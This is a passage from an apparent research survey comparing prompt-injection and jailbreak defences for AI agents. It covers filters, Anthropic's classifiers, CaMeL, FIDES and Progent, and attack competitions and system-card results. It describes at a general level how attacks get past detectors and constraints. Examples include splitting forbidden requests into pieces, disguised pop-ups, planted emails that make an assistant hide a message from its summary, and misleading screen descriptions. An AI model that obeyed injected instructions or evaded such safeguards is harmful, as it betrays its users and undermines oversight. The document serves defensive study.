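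*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same tasks. The researchers tested seven defences, including PromptGuard and PIGuard, on Qwen3-4B, a small model. On average, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These gaps are much smaller than those in the twelve-defence study, which suggests that the strength of an adaptive attacker matters as much as whether the attack is labelled adaptive. The paper proposes a new defence, so the researchers had a reason to show that existing ones fall short.

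The objection about generous budgets applies least to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The attacker knew how each defence worked but could not see its internal numbers, and had at most ten rounds to revise an attack. The attacks were pop-ups that looked like ordinary website notices, with buttons that led to a harmful page or download. An attack counted as a failure if a detector raised an alarm before the agent completed the harmful action.

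Attacks still succeeded in about 92% of cases on average, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. These averages combine detectors, checks on proposed actions and protective prompts, so they do not measure detectors alone. The attacker also received the defence's explanations as feedback. The harmful address was not visible in the screenshot, so a detector that sees only the screenshot lacks the information it needs, and more training may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks which had worked on one agent worked unchanged on others, so an attacker could practise on their own copy.

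Attackers can also improve on real injections. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection unchanged, the attacks succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. After an automated attacker revised them using feedback from the agent, the average success rate was 79%. That rate is for attacks on agents, not on the new detector, but it shows that a persistent attacker could do much better than the injections now found on websites suggest.

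### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best results for filters come from Anthropic's work on a different problem, stopping users from jailbreaking its models to get detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's first system, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. The company can generate new examples when the rules change.

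That system withstood much of what attackers tried over thousands of hours. But it added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of requests in ordinary use, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built its successor at Anthropic and described it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They also found that attackers could get past it by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question.

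In response, they built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This made attacks harder but cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair of classifiers. They then cut the cost by checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that computes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal numbers as it writes. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

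final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A false alarm at the first stage matters less in this design because it only triggers a second check. The probe also has access to the model's internals, so Ball and colleagues' theorem does not cover it.

Anthropic ran the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests, while the first system's rate was 0.38%. Both rates include justified refusals. The final system used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier.

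Cunningham and colleagues then paid outside testers to attack it. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one high-risk weakness, defined as an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The improvement over earlier versions is less certain than the absolute result. Testers had found 13 high-risk weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation, equivalent to about four in 198,000. They found one in that many attempts on the new version, but the difference could partly be luck. Anthropic's paid testers also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme later found one using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic also designed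 and reported the test of its own product. Still, the attackers were people who could adapt and who worked for money over many hours, and the filter resisted them far better than the injection detectors resisted attacks in their tests.

### Forbidden topics and instructions in context

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers counted successful attacks. In Anthropic's main test, an attack succeeds only if one method gets eight detailed answers. In AgentDojo, a single email to the wrong address is enough. A jailbreak that got the model to answer one forbidden question would therefore fail by Anthropic's standard but succeed by AgentDojo's.

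The tasks also differ in a way that favours Anthropic's filter. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can recognise the harm from the conversation itself. But "Send the file to Maria" may be the user's own request or an instruction planted by an attacker, and the words can be identical. A detector needs the kind of context that was missing in OpenAI's restructuring example to tell them apart, and training on more examples does not supply that context.

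Filtering a narrow topic such as chemical weapons is also easier because few people discuss it with an assistant, so a strict filter disrupts few users. But emails and web pages routinely contain instructions, so an equally strict injection detector will keep blocking invoices, meeting invitations and password reminders.

The attacker also needs less from a hijacked agent than from a jailbroken model. A useful jailbreak has to produce a long and accurate answer, which gives the classifier many chances to detect it, and the disguises that get past a classifier can make the answer less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on difficult science questions, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An injection may need only one simple tool call, which a model can still make correctly even when a disguise has made it less accurate.

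A narrow target can also help filters against prompt injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations meant to stop a model from revealing secrets that the researchers had given it. An automated attacker adapted its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check in ordinary application code that inspected each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check has a narrow target because its developers know exactly what it must block. The result is strong evidence for that check but not a guarantee, because a manipulated model could in principle disguise a secret in a form that the code does not recognise.

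The developer of an email assistant could use the same approach for passwords or account numbers that should never appear in outgoing mail. It would not help with a colleague's salary details, which may be proper to send to payroll but not to anyone else.

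## Controlled tests of designs that limit what an agent can do

Several research groups have built agents that decide what to do before they read outside text, or that have separate software check every tool call. In tests, attacks on these agents usually succeed less often than attacks on agents with filters. But they also complete fewer tasks, and in one test the strictest design completed none.

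### CaMeL on the email assistant

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines two language models with an interpreter, a program that runs code step by step. Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise today's messages, and one contains the stranger's instruction to find a colleague's salary details and send them out.

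1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches today's messages, has another model summarise them, and shows the user the summary.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the messages, without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and writes the summary.
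4. The interpreter records where each value came from. It marks the summary, for example, as derived from strangers' emails.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these records with a security policy, which permits or blocks the call.

The quarantined model may follow the stranger's instructions, but it can only return text. The program has no step that looks up salaries or sends mail, so the assistant does neither.

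The policy matters when the program does send something. If the user asks the assistant to send the minutes to the address in Dana's last email, the program must include a send call, and the quarantined model must find the address. Someone emailing the user under Dana's name could supply a different address. A policy that accepts recipients only from trusted sources would block that call, but it would also block Dana's real address unless the user approved it.

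*CaMeLoT* (2026) attributes these protections to separate mechanisms in CaMeL, which it extends with rules in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. The division between the two models protects control flow (which steps run and in what order). The records attached to data, which CaMeL calls capabilities, protect data flow (the values those steps use).

Reruns in *The LLMbda Calculus* show that CaMeL's protection depends heavily on its policy checks. With the checks off, injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials in one attack category on the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The division between models also failed in two trials without a policy, when the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, because the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the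 file.

CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful injections, which *The LLMbda Calculus* also examines. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document, a case that CaMeL's designers exclude from its protections. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program counted the quotation as a successful attack.

Outside tests found that CaMeL fails many ordinary tasks and uses more computation than an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. The researchers had to connect CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may account for some of the failures. The paper proposes a competing design, which completed 59 of the tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL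 on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that, on the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate form of an idea that developers can also apply more simply. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

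1. Action-selector: the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. The developer has to foresee every useful action, and the agent cannot interpret what it finds.
2. Plan-then-execute: the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside data, and that data cannot add a call. The agent cannot handle a task whose next step depends on an earlier result, and an attacker can still change the content of an email that the plan sends.
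3. Map-reduce: a separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. One document cannot affect how the agent handles another, but the task has to divide into independent pieces.
4. Dual LLM: a privileged model uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, which it handles only through placeholders. A quarantined model reads the text and has no tools. The privileged model has to plan without knowing what the text contains.
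5. Code-then-execute: the model writes a complete program before the agent touches any outside data, as in CaMeL. The program cannot gain new steps later, so the model has to anticipate every situation it may meet.
6. Context-minimization: the application removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply, so instructions hidden in the prompt cannot shape that reply. The model loses any detail in the prompt that would have helped it answer.

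Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyze how the patterns would apply to ten applications but do not measure attack success. Their analysis shows how a pattern can work as designed and still allow some attacks. For example, a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command cannot run anything else, but an injection could still cause it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

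They expect the patterns to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because they think the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on untrusted messages. An attacker could still influence the recipients or text of an email the user asked for, so they also consider having the user review it.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES labels data and hides untrusted text behind placeholders. It lets the main model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check three new emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, create the calendar event.

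The main model cannot plan this task without learning something about the emails, so it asks the quarantined model a question that allows only "yes" or "no". If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the participants into a placeholder, which the main model passes to the calendar tool. An attacker could cause a false appointment with details of their choosing, but could not send the main model an instruction through a yes-or-no answer. FIDES's labels can record how much information an answer can carry, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text and reject a free-form one.

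The Microsoft researchers tested a version of FIDES without these restricted answers on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and a fixed attack. After excluding cases that AgentDojo had misjudged or that did no harm, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With policies on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The labels and policies therefore provided the protection, and FIDES's placeholders are meant to make a protected agent more useful.

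FIDES recovered only some of the task completion lost to policies. Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. The paper highlights the 8% gain over the ordinary agent with policies, but FIDES's completion rate was still about 34 percentage points below that of the agent without them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model that used the placeholders better, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies grew to 16%.

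The loss varied by type of work. FIDES completed 59% of office tasks, compared with 75% for the undefended agent, and 53% of banking tasks, compared with 99%. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES blocks by design.

The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted in FIDES if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Every attack in the test therefore arrived through a field already labelled untrusted, an advantage that a developer would lack.

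### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and puts a rule checker between it and its tools. Each rule names a tool and limits how the agent may use it, such as by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. The checker blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and may propose changes after a tool returns a result. That result can contain an injection, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. The change takes effect automatically only if

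A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows. In other words, the new rules may not permit anything that the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in Alice's weekly email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent mail, posted on Slack, so the model proposes to allow reading mail and posting, and the user approves. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. If this leads the model to propose a rule that allows sending email, the solver detects that the rule would expand the agent's permissions, and the user can refuse it.

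With GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that utility on both benchmarks stayed close to its level without Progent.

These figures come from a setting that approves every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver could not refuse anything, so the low rates depended on the model writing sensible rules even after it had read injected text. With rules fixed after the user's first request, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, it was zero. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so this person would have had few to review during a task.

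### Tasks that need an open-ended plan

AgentDojo may make all of these designs look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Microsoft's researchers used a broader definition, counting any task where the planner has to see a result before it can choose the right action. Their percentages work out to about 20 tasks. The share is 5% for office work and 10% for travel, but more than 40% for banking and Slack.

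Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that all require replanning. The tasks average 7.1 steps, twice the AgentDojo average. Each includes an outside instruction that the agent should follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first.

An undefended agent running on GPT-4o completed 53% of these tasks. CaMeL completed none on GPT-4o or the three other models in the main comparison, because its program could not include steps that became clear only later. Progent completed 7% on GPT-4o and 25% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It struggled to assign the right permissions when there were more tools, and over a long task it eventually blocked nearly every useful action.

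DRIFT, a related design, did best of the three, with 30% on GPT-4o and 37% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It draws up a plan and a checklist of permitted values, lets a validator approve some departures from the plan, and uses a model to delete injected instructions from what the agent reads. This last step is a filter, so DRIFT combines input filtering with limits on what the agent can do.

These figures do not predict how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues chose tasks that its design rules out. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but a real product could pause and ask when its plan no longer fits.

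Nobody knows what share of real requests needs an open-ended plan. Microsoft's figure of 5% for office tasks supports the view that an email assistant can usually plan ahead. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoDojo* that people typically delegate details instead of spelling them out. They sorted requests by how much the user specifies, and found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever the content said. A fixed plan cannot serve these requests, so a developer has to either stop supporting requests like "deal with this email" or give up most of the protection.

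### Agents that operate a computer

An agent that works through a screen is harder to constrain, because its main action is a click at some position. A click can log in, delete a file or open a malicious site, so a policy cannot separate safe clicks from harmful ones without information about what is on the screen.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model never sees the screen. It writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined model describes the screen, a separate check compares the description with the expected situation, and the interpreter chooses the matching branch. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

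The researchers report that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. That figure is the share of tasks the protected system solved at least once in five attempts, out of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. On a single attempt, it solved only 28%. A user who relied on five attempts would need some way to tell which one had succeeded, and a failed attempt might already have changed files.

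The paper also claims an improvement of up to 19% for a small model, UI-TARS, when the protected agent had three attempts. With one attempt, the protected agent solved 51 of 339 automatically scored tasks, while the undefended agent solved 60.

Foerster and colleagues adapted both CaMeL and FIDES. Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and their version of FIDES used 29.6 times as many because its planner rereads the whole history at every step.

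Neither version can take an action that the planner did not write, but an attacker can steer the program into the wrong branch by misleading the quarantined model about what is on the screen. In one test, an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice got the agent to visit a site of the attacker's choosing. Checking the screen against the page's code stopped only some of these advertisements. A second model used as a check could not catch the fake notices without rejecting too many legitimate pages. Foerster and colleagues left out data policies because these need tools with a fixed meaning.

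### Further independent tests

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT against injections that tamper with the user's own task instead of giving the agent a new one. Attacks against CaMeL succeeded 1.0% to 1.7% of the time in every breakdown of the results, but CaMeL completed only 13% of ordinary tasks. Progent completed 75% but let through 10% to 25% of attacks. A rule that allows a payment gives little protection against an attack that alters the payment, unless the rule also fixes the amount and the recipient.

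The same paper tested DRIFT's filter on its own. The agent completed 98% of ordinary tasks with only the filter and 89% with the full design, which also checks the agent's plan. Attacks succeeded about equally often in both cases, so in this test checking the plan reduced utility and added little security.

*INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a shell, a program that runs typed operating-system commands, and found no clear benefit. Across five models, nine of the ten results were statistically indistinguishable from those of an undefended agent. Progent also cut utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility measurements. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. One possible reason for the result is that a shell is a single tool that can do almost anything, so an agent allowed to use it can do nearly everything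 an attacker needs.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that when agents work together, protecting each one with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. CaMeL treats the request it receives as trusted, but that request may come from another agent that has read an injection.

The table collects the main results. Figures in brackets are for the same agent without the defence.

| Design | Tester, task set and model | Utility | Attack success | Added cost |
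|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | *SecureClaw*, AgentDojo | 30% | 0% | – |
| CaMeL | *Indirect Prompt Injections*, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | – | – | 2.82 times the input and 2.73 times the output tokens |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 0% (53%) | 0% (38%) | – |
| CaMeL | *Beyond Instruction Override*, task tampering, several models | 13% | 1–2% | – |
| CaMeL for computers | Foerster and colleagues, OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved | 28% on one attempt, 57% in five | Misleading adverts succeeded | 1.88 times the tokens |
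| FIDES | Its designers, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 50% (84%) | No successes (152) | Extra model calls |
| Progent | Its designers, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Close to undefended | 1.0% (39.9%) | Approval for 6% of rule changes, if not automatic |
| Progent | Li and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 7% (53%) | 2% (38%) | – |
| Progent | *Beyond Instruction Override*, task tampering, several models | 75% | 10–25% | – |
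| DRIFT | Li and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 30% (53%) | 1% (38%) | – |
| PIGuard (filter) | Li and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 10% (53%) | 2% (38%) | – |
| PromptGuard 2 (filter) | Li and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 60% (53%) | 27% (38%) | – |

Readers can rank the rows from Li and colleagues against each other, and do the same with the two from *Beyond Instruction Override*, because each group comes from a single experiment with the same tasks and attacks. In other comparisons, a difference between designs may come from the tasks, the model or how the testers connected the design to the benchmark. The FIDES and Progent results on AgentDojo come from those systems' developers.

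### How the designs compare with filters

Li and colleagues' test is one of the few to compare filters and limits on actions against the same attacks. Its results do not support the idea that filters reduce utility less. PIGuard stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed only 10% of tasks because the filter could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Protect AI's detector reduced utility to zero on GPT-4o. PromptGuard 2 kept utility high when there was no attack but let more than a quarter of attacks succeed. DRIFT stopped slightly more attacks than PIGuard, and the agent completed three times as many tasks with it.

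Meta SecAlign, a hardened model, offered the best balance in that test, with 55% utility and a 9% attack success rate. But Li and colleagues used one fixed attack template, which they describe as relatively weak against the latest models. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search had defeated Meta SecAlign in nearly every case, so this balance might not hold against a serious attacker.

Ma and colleagues tested filters and limits against the same adaptive attacker. Their program places an injection where the agent will read it, counts how often it works, and has a language model improve it. The attacker does not know which defence is in place. On an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, five defences stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent, and the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28%.

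This is the most direct evidence that limiting actions works better than filtering against attackers who adapt, though it covers only one design on one small model. The researchers also tested ten defences across five models and concluded that most either lose considerable utility or are insecure.

The attacker was weaker than Nasr and colleagues' search, which had access to the detector's confidence scores. Their study left CaMeL out because the attack could not work in most of the chosen cases. That is a strength of CaMeL's design, but it also means the best-known adaptive study did not test other ways to attack it.

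CaMeL's privileged model never reads the attacker's instruction, so a determined attacker would stop rewording it and look for a mislabelled field, a policy with an exception, a user who approves too readily or, if the agent operates a computer, a branch of the program worth triggering. Foerster and colleagues searched for such branches and found them. Researchers have tested mistakes in labels and policies much less, partly because they usually write both for the benchmark they are about to use.

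### Who writes the policies

A developer using CaMeL has to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may receive. *MetaPI* (2026) used the default policy engine, which allows every call, so CaMeL's only protection came from its fixed plan. *Beyond Instruction Override* wrote policies for its own actions and labelled individual fields in each tool's results. The two papers therefore tested quite different defences, and a product described as "using CaMeL" could resemble either.

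Progent avoids most of this work by having a model write the rules, but the model occasionally makes mistakes. On ASB, most of Progent's failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When people with that knowledge wrote the rules, the attack success rate fell to zero.

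Progent accepts permanent rules that the model cannot override, so a company could set the few most important limits itself, such as who may receive payments, and let the model write the rest. For the email assistant, a permanent rule against sending to new outside addresses would block the salary leak, whatever rules the model wrote for a particular request.

### When the attacker wants a false answer

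All of these designs control actions, but some attackers only want the agent to mislead its user. A stranger might want the morning summary to leave out a warning from the bank. CaMeL and FIDES would keep the stranger's email away from the privileged model, but the quarantined model would still read it and could write a false summary. The FIDES researchers give the example of an email that instructs the model to return an empty summary. A stricter policy could stop the agent from passing on anything derived from untrusted text, but that would also block accurate summaries.

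Progent's threat model excludes attacks on text. It also excludes attacks that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options, because the user has authorised the resulting purchase. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds the same gaps in four separately built systems and suggests that they are a general limit of information-flow defences.

Filters do no better here. *PIArena* (2026) calls defences that look for instructions inherently ineffective when the attacker's goal matches the user's task, as in corrupting the answer to a question, because the injected text can be plain disinformation that contains no instruction.

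Map-reduce can at least limit the damage. If a recruiter's system rates each application with a separate model, a candidate who hides an instruction in their CV can raise their own rating but cannot lower anyone else's.

*PIArena* suggests comparing claims with trusted outside sources. For example, an assistant could check a supplier's account number against the company's records, but it may have no trusted source for checking a stranger's claim that tomorrow's meeting has moved.

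## Attack competitions and vendor tests of model resistance

If models ignored injected instructions reliably enough, builders would have less need to choose between filters and impact constraints. Public attack competitions and the system cards that vendors publish with new models show how close models are to that level of reliability. Both rely on red teaming, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

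### The 2025 agent competition

The security company Gray Swan held a month-long competition in March and April 2025, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Nearly 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models. In each of 44 scenarios, the agent had rules to follow and simulated tools to use. A medical assistant, for example, had to keep each patient's records from other patients.

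Participants got agents to break their rules more than 60,000 times, in roughly 3% of attempts, and every model failed at least once in every scenario. Zou and colleagues report higher success rates per user session, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The gap was widest for attacks meant to make the agent take a forbidden action, where the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. Some scenarios asked for forbidden content, such as malicious code or scams, so the competition measured jailbreaks as well as prompt injection.

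Many attacks also worked on models they were not written for. Those that worked on the more resistant models usually worked on the weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to share weaknesses. One template, in which the attacker changed only the harmful task, caused violations in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on another, and a company that runs agents on several models cannot assume they will fail independently.

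Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models came close to 100%. Since every attack had already worked on some model, these rates measure how often successful attacks work again, not how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. GPT-4.5 is far larger than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly more resistant. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. So in spring 2025, developers could not expect general progress in AI to solve the problem.

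### The follow-up on indirect injection

Gray Swan's next competition covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message gets the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

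Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate until the competition ended, so participants had probably not found all the models' weaknesses.

The researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Between 44% and 81% of the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

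Dziemian and colleagues found that resistance depended more on who had trained a model, and how, than on its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The researchers conclude that builders need designs that restrict agents and keep untrusted text from influencing their decisions. Their results support the premise that every tested model was still open to attack after training. For the claim that restrictive designs would help, they cite other work, including CaMeL.

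### An email assistant with filters

Unlike these two competitions, Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge added outside defences. It simulated an email assistant much like the one in this report's running example. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails between December 2024 and April 2025. Each email was meant to make the assistant send a message to an address chosen by the organisers.

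The four levels differed in what the simulated user asked:

- Level 1: summarise the two latest emails, one of which is the attacker's.
- Level 2: summarise the ten latest emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- Level 3: answer a question about a project. The attacker's email has to rank among the ten most relevant.
- Level 4: answer a question about a budget. The attacker also has to make the assistant send out a profit figure from another email.

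The organisers tested four defences separately and then together. Spotlighting marks outside text, and Prompt Shields classifies it. The LLM judge is a language model prompted to flag injections. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads outside text to detect whether the text has changed the model's task. The assistant ran on either Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned which steps of an attack had worked, but could not see the assistant's reply.

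In the first phase, about 3,000 of 370,724 submissions (less than 1%) succeeded at every step. Detectors flagged another 21,400 that had produced exactly the message the attacker wanted. The model called the send tool for about 4% of the emails that the detectors missed, compared with 19% of those they flagged. This suggests that disguising an attack often weakened it, although the missed emails include some harmless ones that participants sent to probe the defences.

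The table shows how many submissions a team made, on average, before first beating each detector. It covers only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Level | Prompt Shields | TaskTracker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 224 | 677 |
| 2 | 49 | 129 | 225 |
| 3 | 46 | 86 | 518 |
| 4 | 55 | 165 | 535 |
| All levels | 89 | 159 | 506 |

Teams varied greatly, so small differences in the table mean little. Level 1 looks hardest partly because teams often worked on one level first, then applied what they learned to other levels. But GPT-4o-mini also seemed easier to manipulate when it had more emails to read.

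### What stacking defences achieved

Abdelnabi and colleagues report that, for Level 4 on GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried to beat Prompt Shields eventually did. The share was 53% for Spotlighting, 44% for TaskTracker, 32% for the LLM judge and 17% for all four defences together.

Stacking the four defences therefore roughly halved the success rate compared with the best single defence. If they had failed independently, only about 4% of teams would have beaten them all (0.60 × 0.53 × 0.44 × 0.32). The actual rate was higher, perhaps because the same skills help against several defences or because the strongest teams were the ones that attempted the full stack. A builder who multiplies the failure rates of separate filters is likely to overestimate their combined protection.

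In the second phase, which was shorter and used only Levels 1 and 2, the organisers strengthened the defences and added a blocklist that also recognised paraphrases of earlier attacks. Participants made almost 91,000 submissions across all the second-phase challenges. None beat the full stack on GPT-4o-mini, but the leaderboard shows three solves at Level 1 on Phi-3. The organisers changed several defences at once, so their results cannot show which change helped most.

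Stacking detectors also increased false alarms. On 1,000 real business emails from Enron, Prompt Shields flagged none, the LLM judge flagged 5% and the full set of detectors flagged 10%. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider the 10% rate too high for a product without further calibration.

In a replay of first-phase attacks that had triggered the send tool, the judge alone caught 99.4% and the full set of detectors caught 99.8%. By this measure, the extra detectors add almost nothing except false alarms. They helped more against teams that could adapt their attacks, but not enough to be reliable. In the twelve-defence study, where attackers had more detailed feedback, combining detectors did not stop the attacks.

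### Results in system cards

Vendors test their own models on different tasks, with different numbers of attempts and different safeguards. Anthropic's system cards give some of the most detailed figures. In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. With safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attacks succeeded in 129 test environments.

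Safeguards helped less against a persistent attacker in an earlier test. VentureBeat reports that the February system card for Opus 4.6 gives results for attacks on an agent that operates a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on one attempt and 78.6% within 200. With safeguards, 57.1% still succeeded within 200. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards. The tasks and the kind of input also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much restricting the agent helped.

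Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 compares several companies' models on a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results:

| Model | Success after 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
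| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 20.8% |

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and Meta and, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, helped develop the benchmark. OpenAI's system cards are hard to compare with them. The GPT-5.5 card reports a robustness score for attacks that OpenAI already knew about, aimed at the model's connections to outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for direct injection in GPT-5.6 and higher ones when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Gray Swan's tests provide the comparison figures for Google's models.

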